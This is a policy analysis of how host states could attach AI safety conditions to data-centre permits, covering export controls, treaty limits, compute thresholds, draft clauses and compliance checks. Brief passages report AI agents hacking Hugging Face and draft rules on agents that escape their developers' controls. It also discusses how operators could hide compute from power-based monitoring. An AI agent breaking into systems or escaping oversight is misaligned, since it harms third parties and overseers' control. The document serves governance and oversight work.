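A host state may have to accept conditions to get chips, as the Emirates did. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) reports that the deal gave the American side a board seat and pushed G42 to cut its ties with Huawei, the Chinese technology company. When the United States approved chips for a Microsoft-run site in the Emirates, the licence restricted access by staff from embargoed countries or blacklisted organisations.

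A plan announced in May 2025 would let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. That November the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on condition that the companies met security and reporting requirements. With their servers, 35,000 such chips would fill roughly two-thirds of the imagined site.

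In July 2026 the United States moved the Emirates into a favoured group of countries, so the Emirati government and approved companies can now import advanced chips without a licence. The companies that benefit include G42, Core42 and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). But according to Baker McKenzie, both the buyer and every end user must be on the approved list. One unapproved customer at the imagined site could bring the licence requirement back.

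The United States upgraded the UAE's export-control status for reasons that had little to do with AI safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* cites the country's defence partnership with the United States and its support during the war with Iran. Morgan Lewis's *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) adds that the UAE committed to protecting sensitive American technology. This is a security condition on the chips, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model.

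Some Americans thought the terms were too generous. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found it unclear what the United States had received in return. Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The export rule promised favourable treatment for MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor that had used a digital currency linked to the Trump family in a $2 billion deal.

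### The November 2026 rule and Malaysia

The United States treated Malaysia more strictly. On 19 November 2026 it began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because it considered these countries likely smuggling routes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, subject to reporting. An Australian operator at the Johor site would generally need a licence, but Amazon would not. The rule favours American operators, over whom the American government can also claim jurisdiction based on nationality.

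The same rule restricts remote access worldwide. A data centre needs a licence if it will supply "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the limit. With their servers, they would draw about 1 MW, or 1% of the imagined site's computing load.

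The operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work, because linked data centres count together. The rule also covers chips that are already installed, so an operator that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs a licence. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Computing for shopping and social-media recommendations is exempt.

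This permission comes closer to controlling AI training at a foreign site than any other described so far. The bureau wrote the rule partly to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. But the rule depends on the customer's nationality, so it would not stop an American developer from training a dangerous model at the same site without testing it.

The American rule also puts pressure on host governments. The Commerce Department says it will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export system. If a host did nothing to enforce the rule, every operator on its territory could lose access to chips.

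Malaysia has mostly gone along with the US rules on AI chips. Its trade minister said operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements.

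On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six related entities, three of them listed in Malaysia. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia's trade ministry then asked MIDA, the agency that approves data-centre investments, to tell operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. So MIDA can tell the whole industry at short notice to turn away particular customers. It could circulate a safety requirement the same way, though operators would have less reason to comply if ignoring it didn't put their chip supply at risk.

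Several states can have an interest in the same computers, as in a case involving one of the blacklisted companies. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to YTL, a Malaysian company. Malaysia had authority over the building, China over Alibaba and the United States over the chips. The report doesn't establish that Alibaba trained a model there.

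Malaysia's cooperation has limits. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that he would accept American conditions on American companies but would not let them keep out investors from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was talking about companies that make chips in Malaysia, so it is unclear how far his position covers data centres that rent out chips. Malaysia has a financial interest in keeping both American and Chinese investors. Mustaffa reports that Americans accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and Chinese investors for about 38 billion.

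### The Sanders bill's export ban

The bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt data-centre construction at home and use limits on chip exports to press other countries to pass safety laws. Sanders' text orders the commerce secretary to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without "statutes or regulations that are comparable" to the laws Sanders wants from Congress. Those laws would include government approval of AI products before release.

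This would reverse the incentives in the earlier example of two hosts competing for one data centre, where the investment was worth $100 million to each and the condition $20 million. Suppose that a host without the condition can't get chips:

| | B keeps the condition | B drops the condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the condition | $70 million each | A gets $120 million, B gets $20 million |
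| A drops the condition | A gets $20 million, B gets $120 million | Nothing for either |

Each host now does better by keeping the condition. The ban would work only if hosts had no other source of chips, which is a fair assumption for now. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project that disclosed which chips it used. A long ban would give hosts a strong reason to buy from Huawei instead, and the United States would lose its influence over those sites.

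The clause has serious problems as drafted. It would take effect the day the bill became law, before the United States itself had the laws that other countries would have to match. Those laws also go well beyond AI safety. Even the EU would probably fail to match them, since its AI Act doesn't require a government to approve each model before release. The bill also doesn't define "comparable".

A safety condition in one site's permit would almost certainly not satisfy the bill, which requires national laws on releasing AI products. The bill would push hosts towards safety rules on releasing models, not on training them. A narrower version could exempt countries that require capability tests of models trained on their territory. A host could then adopt such a condition knowing that it would help to secure its access to chips.

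### Investors' claims when the rules change

Investment treaties that let foreign companies take a state to an international tribunal typically promise those companies fair treatment. They also promise compensation if the state takes a company's property, either directly or by regulating it so heavily that it loses most of its value. A tribunal normally can't strike down a host state's condition, but it can order the state to pay compensation.

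The closest precedent is a dispute over cooling water for a coal-fired power station in Hamburg. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned energy company, was building the station when the city attached strict limits to its permit to use water from the Elbe. In 2009 Vattenfall brought a claim against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty for about €1.4 billion. The two sides settled, and Hamburg issued a permit with weaker limits. The claim therefore led the city to weaken its limits even though no tribunal had decided whether they broke the treaty.

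Governments have won cases too. In 2016 a tribunal rejected the tobacco company Philip Morris's challenge to Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets because the rules were a reasonable way to protect public health. Newer treaties protect governments more explicitly. Under the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Malaysia, Singapore and Britain, non-discriminatory rules to protect public welfare "do not constitute indirect expropriations, except in rare circumstances".

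The operator of the imagined site would have a weak claim that a capability test amounted to expropriation. Three week-long pauses would cost $138 million, about 1.4% of a typical project's value, and the operator could keep selling inference. A claim of unfair treatment would be stronger if officials had promised in writing not to add such a test. Closing the site after one failed test would be even riskier for the state, because it could destroy most of the site's value.

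Treaty protection depends on the investor's nationality. The United States and Malaysia have no modern investment treaty that lets American companies bring such claims, but a Singaporean builder could bring them under the CPTPP. An American company might invest through a Singaporean subsidiary to gain the same protection, although the agreement lets Malaysia deny its benefits to shell companies. An AI developer that only rents computers may not count as an investor.

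### Source code and the location of computing

Trade agreements also limit what a government can ask of foreign technology companies. Under the CPTPP, a member can't require a company from another member to "use or locate computing facilities in that Party's territory" as a condition of doing business there. A safety condition would normally comply, because it applies to a developer that has already chosen the site. A rule that only models trained in Malaysia could be sold to Malaysians could breach this provision. However, the agreement allows an exception for "a legitimate public policy objective" if the rule doesn't discriminate unfairly or restrict more than it needs to.

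Another CPTPP clause stops members from requiring "transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition for importing, selling or using software. Whether source code, the text that programmers write, includes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is unsettled. The clause applies only to mass-market software, which an unfinished model probably isn't, and it excludes software for critical infrastructure. It also protects only companies from member countries, so it usually wouldn't cover an American developer.

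American developers may have better protection under the trade agreement that Malaysia and the United States signed in October 2025. It bars Malaysia from discriminating against American digital services and from making American companies hand over technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge in order to do business there. A duty to report large training runs and a test in which officials put questions to the model should both be compatible with the agreement, but a demand for a copy of the weights probably would not be.

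An American developer could also argue that a compute threshold is discriminatory. Few companies outside the United States and China can afford the largest training runs, so a Malaysian rule that applied to everyone would fall mainly on American companies. Malaysia could answer that it chose the threshold because of the models' abilities, and its case would be stronger if it held Chinese developers to the same rule.

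The agreement's practical force is uncertain. It could take effect only after both governments completed their domestic procedures. Malaysia had signed it to reduce US emergency tariffs, but the US Supreme Court ruled against those tariffs in February 2026. The Straits Times quotes Anwar as saying in December that the American conditions were "subject to the existing agreements", without naming those agreements. Malaysian officials should check which commitments are in force before they draft a safety condition. If Malaysia broke one, the United States would be more likely to respond through tariffs or chip licences than to go to a tribunal.

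Security exceptions give governments more leeway. The CPTPP lets a member take any measure "that it considers necessary" to protect its "essential security interests", which leaves most of the judgement to the member. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would fit this exception fairly well, but a general duty to show that a model was beneficial would not.

### The American debate about building abroad

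American experts disagree about whether their companies should build large AI data centres overseas, and each side could use a host's safety condition to support its case. A War on the Rocks article favours building them, arguing that each site extends American influence because partners that depend on American chips and cloud services have to follow American rules. It recommends contracts that automatically reduce a partner's computing if a banned supplier or customer gains access, along with records that American auditors can inspect.

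Egan wants the United States to supply partners with plenty of computing but keep the most advanced training at home and in its closest allies. Under that policy, Malaysia would mostly host smaller training runs and inference, so any conditions it imposed would rarely affect the models that worry people most. Britain and Australia, which Egan names as trusted partners for frontier AI, would have more chance to influence those models.

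Brookings is more worried about dependence. Host states may be able to make companies disclose data or "alter operations", and they could use this power in a diplomatic dispute if much of the American AI industry relied on foreign sites. In its paper, Brookings compares the danger to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it doesn't expect AI data centres to become as concentrated. A permit that stops a training run until the model passes a test lets the host state alter operations, so people worried about dependence would probably oppose it even if they liked the test.

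The host state and the United States depend on each other, because the host can shut down a data centre immediately and the United States can withhold the next generation of chips. The host's threat is more useful in a sudden crisis, and the American threat is more useful in a long dispute. The host now has more to lose, because a data centre is of little use without chips. That could change if, as Brookings fears, American developers put so much of their training abroad that they couldn't quickly replace it.

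### When a home state would object

The current American government would probably oppose a condition that delayed an American developer or gave foreign officials access to its model. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. A rule that let a host state stop a training run because of a capability test could easily attract the same threat. The United States might also object on security grounds, since the test results could show a foreign agency how a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

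Withholding chips would be an awkward way for the United States to punish a host if the data centre belongs to an American company, because that company would lose its investment too. Tariffs on the host's other exports would avoid this problem, so a small host that sells a lot to the United States has reason to be cautious about imposing conditions, even if no treaty forbids them.

A reporting duty would cause less trouble, and the United States might want the reports. According to War on the Rocks, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies report when foreign customers used them to train large AI models. Malaysia could collect the same information from Australian, Singaporean and Malaysian operators. The November 2026 rule already makes operators find out who owns their customers, so they would already have much of the paperwork. American developers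 would still want assurances that Malaysia would keep their plans secret.

The United States would also probably welcome conditions that protected its companies' models from theft, or that applied mainly to Chinese developers. But Malaysia could lose Chinese investment if it aimed a rule at those developers. Applying the same condition to all developers would be fairer and easier to defend under trade law, though it might annoy both the United States and China.

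A developer's home state can change its attitude much faster than the developer can move a data centre. If Congress passed a law requiring safety tests, American developers would already have to run them, so a host that asked for the results would add little cost. Without such a law, a host could offer to accept a test by the American government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The host would have less say over what the test covered, but the United States could hardly object that the examiners were foreign.

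## Writing a safety condition for a training run

Even if a host state has the legal authority to impose a safety condition and the developer is willing to accept it, the host still has to specify in writing who must act, which training runs the condition covers and what it requires. The most practical design is probably a permit that binds the data-centre operator and a separate agreement that binds the AI developer, with duties that depend on the total computation used in a run.

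### Who has to comply

The builder is the easiest company to bind because it applies for the permit. But it may sell the site as soon as construction ends, and it usually knows nothing about the models that will be trained there. It can at least promise to hand the site over only to an operator that accepts the condition.

The data-centre operator is on site every day, knows who its customers are and can cut them off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues for regulating AI through these companies, which it calls compute providers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took this approach by requiring them to identify and report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department's draft rules extended the identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

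A data-centre operator usually can't test a customer's model. Only the AI developer can provide a copy of the model or explain what it plans to train, and the developer may not hold a permit from the host state. The condition should therefore bar the operator from supplying computing power for a large training run until the developer has signed an agreement with the host state's agency. If the developer's commitments appeared only in the rental contract, the operator might be the only party able to enforce them, and few operators would want to sue their largest customer.

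The agreement also has to name the right company. A developer could rent the site through a subsidiary or pay a contractor to do the training, so the duty should fall on whoever will own the model and on its affiliates. Some companies both run data centres and develop models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that large technology companies training on their own chips could keep the same records as companies that rent chips to others.

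### From megawatts to FLOP

A host could apply the duty to every site above a certain power, to every customer with a certain number of chips, or to every training run above a compute threshold. Power is the simplest to measure, but it says little about training unless officials also know which chips the site uses. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives the formula that connects them:

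total operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, normally 20% to 60% when training language models. Suppose the imagined 100-megawatt site has 70,000 Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days:

70,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) = 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

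The Blackwell chips that the United States approved for the Gulf in late 2025 are faster. Each has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the same 16-bit number format and draws roughly 1.9 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so about 52,500 would fit.

| At 40% utilisation | H100 | Blackwell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips at the site | 70,000 | 52,500 |
| Total after 90 days | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
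| Time to reach 10^25 | 4.1 days | 2.2 days |
| Time to reach 10^26 | 41 days | 22 days |
| Computing load needed to reach 10^26 in 90 days | 46 MW | 25 MW |

These times are approximate. The H100s would take 83 days to reach 10^26 at 20% utilisation and 28 days at 60%. Training in an 8-bit format roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the Blackwell site would reach 10^26 in about 11 days.

The last row shows why site power is a poor trigger. A rule for sites above 46 MW would have been about right for the H100, but a site half that size could now do the same run. The rule would also cover data centres that do no AI training.

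A trigger based on chips works better for deciding which customers an operator should identify. A customer needs about 3,200 H100s, less than a twentieth of the site, to reach 10^25 operations in 90 days, and ten times as many to reach 10^26. Because chips keep getting faster, the rule should set its threshold by the chips' combined peak speed rather than their number. For 3,200 H100s, that speed is about 3 × 10^18 operations per second.

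*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, two of which would regulate computing speed directly. One would license or monitor computing above 10^17 operations per second and prohibit it above 10^19. The other sets both limits ten times higher. The imagined site with H100s has a peak speed of 7 × 10^19 operations per second, so only the stricter proposal would prohibit it. If the site used Blackwell chips, both proposals would prohibit it.

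### Counting the whole run

For duties about the model itself, total FLOP is the best trigger because it is tied to the model rather than the building, though it is still only a rough guide to danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what should attract scrutiny and what officials can measure.

The total has to include computing at other sites. If a developer split a run of 2 × 10^26 equally between three countries, each host would see about 7 × 10^25, and a threshold of 10^26 per site would miss the run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends chip tracking and whistleblower protection, among other measures, to catch such runs. A host can at least apply the duty to any run carried out even partly at its site.

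The condition also has to include later training, because developers often improve a finished model with very little extra computing. In one case that the Joint Research Centre examined, a refinement step took about 5 × 10^20 operations, against 4 × 10^25 for the model's original training. The imagined site could complete that step in 18 seconds. New York's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the model's computing total, according to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026).

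The Joint Research Centre would not count computing used for experiments that the developer abandons. It would also exclude computing used to generate artificial training data, although an introductory passage in the EU's AI Act suggests including it. A host state should choose one rule and write it down, since a developer near the threshold will otherwise choose whichever is more convenient.

Another way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses at each step by the number of word fragments in its training data, and multiply the result by six. The Joint Research Centre reports that this estimate and the one from the hardware formula above normally differ by a factor of two at most. It prefers the hardware formula for regulation because the developer doesn't have to reveal the model's design or the size of its dataset. That is a considerable advantage for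 a host state with little claim to a foreign company's secrets.

### The thresholds now in law

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that California, New York and Illinois all use a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure.

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
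| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California | 10^26 | In force | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| New York | 10^26 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | 10^26 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Publish safety practices, report incidents, undergo independent audits |

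The three states reserve some of these duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations as a guide to which models count as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A training run at the imagined site would pass that threshold in an hour.

The EU's threshold may be too low to single out the most powerful models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would soon exceed it and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computing behind leading models doubles about every six months. If that continues, a host that wants to cover only the largest runs will need to quadruple its threshold every year. But better methods let developers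 get the same abilities from less computing, so raising the threshold could exempt models as dangerous as those it once covered.

It makes sense for the host to use both thresholds, asking for notice at 10^25 and tests at 10^26. The developer often has to notify the European Commission at 10^25 anyway. The imagined site has time for 88 runs of that size in a year, at four days each, and a small agency could file 88 short notices but couldn't arrange tests for 88 models.

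### A modest condition and a demanding one

The modest version asks for notice of large runs and copies of incident reports. In plain legal language, it might read:

> 1. The Operator must not supply computing at the Site for a Large Training Run until the Developer has signed this agreement and given the Agency seven days' notice.
> 2. A Large Training Run is any training that uses the Site and brings the model's expected total, at all sites, above 10^25 operations, or that modifies a model already above that total. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not abandoned experiments.
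> 3. The notice must state the Developer's name, the planned dates, the number and type of chips, the expected total and any other sites involved. One notice may cover several runs.
> 4. If the Developer reports a safety incident involving the model to another government, it must send the Agency a copy the same day, unless the law forbids this.
> 5. The Agency must keep this information confidential and use it only to assess risks from AI models.

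The demanding version adds identity checks, security, capability tests and a pause:

> 1. All the terms of the modest condition apply.
> 2. The Operator must verify the identity and ultimate owner of any customer whose chips have a combined peak speed above 3 × 10^18 operations per second.
> 3. The Operator and the Developer must protect the model's weights to the standard in Schedule A and report any theft or serious attempt within 24 hours.
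> 4. If the Developer expects the total to exceed 10^26 operations, an Approved Tester must test a copy of the model at 5 × 10^25, 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 operations. Training may continue for up to seven days during each test.
> 5. If the model reaches a danger level in Schedule B, or the results are late, the Developer must pause the run until the Agency confirms in writing that the safeguards are adequate. The Agency must decide within ten working days of receiving the results.
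> 6. The Agency may order a pause of up to 72 hours if it has evidence that the run is causing, or is about to cause, serious harm. A longer pause requires a court order.
> 7. The Agency must accept tests by any body listed in Schedule C and may not ask the Developer to repeat them.

Schedule B is the hardest part to write, because "safe" is too vague for a contract. A host could borrow the risks in New York's law, which include expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. To decide whether a model passes, the host could use the developer's own published thresholds. New York requires large developers to define and assess such thresholds in their safety frameworks, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). A developer could choose a threshold that is easy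 to meet, but it would have to publish it.

The definition of an incident also needs care. In New York, stealing a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A host that copied this wording might hear about a theft from its own territory months later, or never. The demanding condition therefore covers the theft itself, whether or not anyone is hurt. This duty also suits a host best, because its police can guard a building much more easily than its officials can judge a model.

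### What each duty costs and reveals

The table uses the earlier Carnegie figure for the site's revenue, about $46 million a week. It assumes that each test occupies 2% of the chips for a week.

| Duty | Rough cost to the developer or operator | What the host gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice and copies of incident reports | About $1 million a year in staff time | Who is training, when and on what scale; news of known incidents |
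| Identity checks | Little extra where American chip rules already require them | The names and owners of large customers |
| Security of weights | Depends on the standard; high if the site needs rebuilding | Less risk of theft, but little knowledge of the model |
| Three tests while training continues | About $3 million in computing, plus the testers' fees | Evidence of dangerous abilities at three stages |
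| Three tests with the chips idle | About $138 million, plus fees | The same evidence, before training goes any further |
| A 72-hour pause | About $20 million | Time to investigate |

The demanding condition is much cheaper if training can continue during the tests, but the host then accepts some risk. In a week, the site with H100s adds about 1.7 × 10^25 operations to the model, more than the EU's threshold for a model's total training. This risk seems reasonable while the developer keeps the model secure and unused, but less so if the developer is already using unfinished versions for its own work.

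A failed test costs the developer far more than a passed one. If the agency took its full ten working days to decide, the developer could lose another $92 million. The developer would therefore want a say in who does the testing and would probably want to run the same tests privately first.

The modest condition lets the host learn which developers are training large models on its territory, which neither Ireland nor Johor seems to know at present, and decide whether to ask for more. It does not show whether a model is dangerous. Recent experience suggests that it is also easier to pass than a stricter condition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding American state bills failed, while modest ones that followed industry practice became law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, another American think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point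 because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Can a host judge the tests?

Judging a capability test takes specialists, whom even large governments struggle to hire. New York is setting up a university centre to evaluate advanced AI systems and help its regulator review developers' safety frameworks. 張 (2026) reports in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* that the state hopes to draw on more than 80 researchers. Johor could hardly assemble a similar group for one site.

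The host may not have to test the model itself, because it can accept another body's results. Schedule C might list Britain's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the EU's AI Office. The Commission has been able to evaluate models itself since August 2026, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The host could also accept results from private auditors. The developer may already be paying for an audit, because Illinois has become the first American state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

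Relying on another body's tests has drawbacks. That body chooses what to test, and it may examine a model only shortly before release, when the host's condition can influence little. An audit might check whether the company followed its own procedures but not what the model can do. The host would still need two or three people who could read the results and notice what was missing.

A shared international tester would suit small host states best, but none exists yet. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries back the idea, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI.

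### Would it repeat other laws?

A developer that sells its model in Europe and New York already has plenty of forms to fill in, even if it trains the model abroad. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part" in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and the AI Act's reach is similarly broad. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If another government asked for the same facts in a different format, it would add cost for no benefit.

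It makes sense for the host state to ask the developer for copies of the reports it files with other governments, which the developer can send with little effort. The host can't count on getting them from those governments. New York, for example, exempts its incident reports from public-records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains.

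The overlap with existing laws is also smaller than it appears. The imagined site could complete a run of 10^25 operations in four days, possibly before the EU's two-week deadline for notice. A developer that sells only in Asia might have no obligations under EU or American state law. Existing laws also rely on what developers report about themselves. An open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), calls for the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing and test results. A host can check the computing figures against the operator's own records.

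For Ireland, the duplication is a legal problem as well as a nuisance, so an Irish condition should probably stop at notice and copies.

### Harm that happens somewhere else

Because a model's worst harms could occur anywhere, a host state can't easily present a safety condition as protecting local residents. But states often take responsibility for what leaves their territory. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged farms across the border in Washington State. Governments also license arms exports, although the weapons would be used in other countries.

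The comparison with Trail is imperfect because fumes cause damage on their own, whereas a model usually needs someone to misuse it, and that person's own government may be better placed to act. But the host is one of the very few governments that can physically stop a given training run. If it has good evidence that the run is dangerous, the fact that most of the victims would be foreigners is a poor reason to let it continue.

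### Why training may be too narrow a target

A safety condition that ends with training would not cover harm done by the finished model. That harm can be serious, particularly when the model runs as an agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, investigated OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has warned that such incidents are likely to recur.

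A compute threshold can also miss a capable model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, explains that developers now get more out of a trained model by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers or connecting it to software tools. As an illustration, an ability that would otherwise require 10^26 operations of training might require only 10^24 if the model does more work each time someone uses it. The imagined site could finish that training in ten hours, and the model would fall below every systemic-risk or frontier threshold now in law. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) concludes that any measure of a model's performance should include inference as well as training.

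Ansari found no existing threshold regime that attaches a duty to inference, but of 20 ways to govern inference, 15 have a technical basis that major AI or cloud companies already use commercially. Companies can verify account holders, restrict the regions where a model runs, limit how fast a customer uses it and suspend a deployment. Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer needs more research, perhaps five to ten years. Electricity is what host states measure best, but measuring the electricity behind each request for oversight is still speculative.

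These tools depend heavily on the operator's cooperation. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Closer monitoring of a model's use also raises privacy problems that monitoring training doesn't, because it can involve reading what millions of people ask the model.

A host could avoid most of those problems by asking for control over emergencies instead of access to conversations. The demanding condition might also require the operator to be able to stop a named customer's computing within an hour. The developer would have to report within 72 hours if its agents broke into another system or escaped its controls. The clause should cover agents under test as well as those working for customers, because an agent can do damage before its developer releases it.

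Such a clause would apply to far more of the site's work if inference really is as much as 80% of AI computing, but it would also be easier to avoid. A developer that disliked it could move its agents' work to a data centre in another country within minutes, without waiting for a run to finish, and the original site's emergency stop could no longer halt that work.

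## Checking compliance and enforcing the condition

Some parts of a safety condition are much easier to check than others. A host state can measure a site's electricity use without the AI developer's help, and the operator's billing records show who rented the chips. Hidden training is harder to detect, though experiments in 2026 suggest that detection is often possible. No measurement at the site can show whether a model passed its safety tests.

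### What the host can measure from outside

Officials can use a site's electricity meter to estimate roughly the most computing it could be doing. If the imagined 100-megawatt site draws 30 MW, its 70,000 H100 chips can't all be working at full speed. Estimating the number of operations from energy use is much less reliable. A run of 10^26 operations that used the whole site would take about 98 gigawatt-hours on H100s but only 53 on the newer Blackwell chips, so officials who didn't know which chips the site had could be wrong by a factor of almost two.

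An operator that wanted to hide work could widen the gap. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that Nvidia's A100 chips use per operation, which varies with the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. In the worst case, inspectors who knew only the total energy used could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could have computed in the declared format. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster format. When inspectors could re-run the declared work and the operator accepted other restrictions, the worst case fell to 0.059. If that fraction held for the imagined site, an operator could still hide 3.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, three times the draft conditions' threshold for notice.

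Cooling data mostly duplicate the power readings, because nearly all the electricity becomes heat. They are most useful at a site with its own generators, whose output the grid company's meter may not record. Cooling 100 MW of computers entirely by evaporation takes about 3.6 million litres of water a day. A site that used that much water while drawing only 60 MW from the grid would almost certainly have another source of power.

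A data centre's electrical transformers and cooling plant limit how much computing it can run, so they are a better guide to its capacity than the size of the building. The host state already has the planning drawings, and inspectors can compare them with the finished site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing this practice from nuclear inspections to look for hidden rooms. It also recommends using the records of companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment.

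Delivery documents can fill the biggest gap in the power data by showing how many chips arrived and of what type. But companies can forge them, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates document checks as having low effectiveness on their own.

Checks on the machines don't show what a model can do. Two models could use the same chips for the same number of days, and only one might give useful help with a biological weapon. The agency therefore needs test results directly from the approved tester, and evidence that the developer gave the tester the right model. One way to check the model is to record a cryptographic fingerprint of its file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with a copy saved at the site.

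### The operator's part

The operator knows far more than the grid company. Lennart Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that operators secure the site and its customers' models, keep records of who uses the computers, verify what customers report, and enforce the rules by restricting access. The paper compares operators to banks, which identify their customers and look into suspicious payments.

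Operators already hold much of the necessary information. The table draws on the paper's review of privacy policies and its conversations with providers.

| Information | Do operators collect it? | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names, payment details and internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting, though customers can falsify some of it |
| Number and type of chips, and hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most computing a customer could have done |
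| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | A closer estimate of the computing actually done |
| Code, data and the model itself | No | Which model ran, and whether a particular test took place |

Billing records may be the most useful evidence, because a customer can hardly alter them. A customer who rents 7,000 of the site's H100s for 30 days can do at most 1.8 × 10^25 operations, and would do about 7 × 10^24 at a normal 40% utilisation. The agency could ask a customer of this size what it was doing and ignore most smaller ones.

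The last row is the main limit. Operators promise not to look at customers' code and data, and few AI developers would rent from one that did. Many newer chips can run work in a sealed area and produce a signed statement about it, which could in principle prove that a test took place without revealing the model. When the paper came out in 2024, nobody had fully validated this for governance purposes. According to the paper, a careful operator and customer can keep out most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group.

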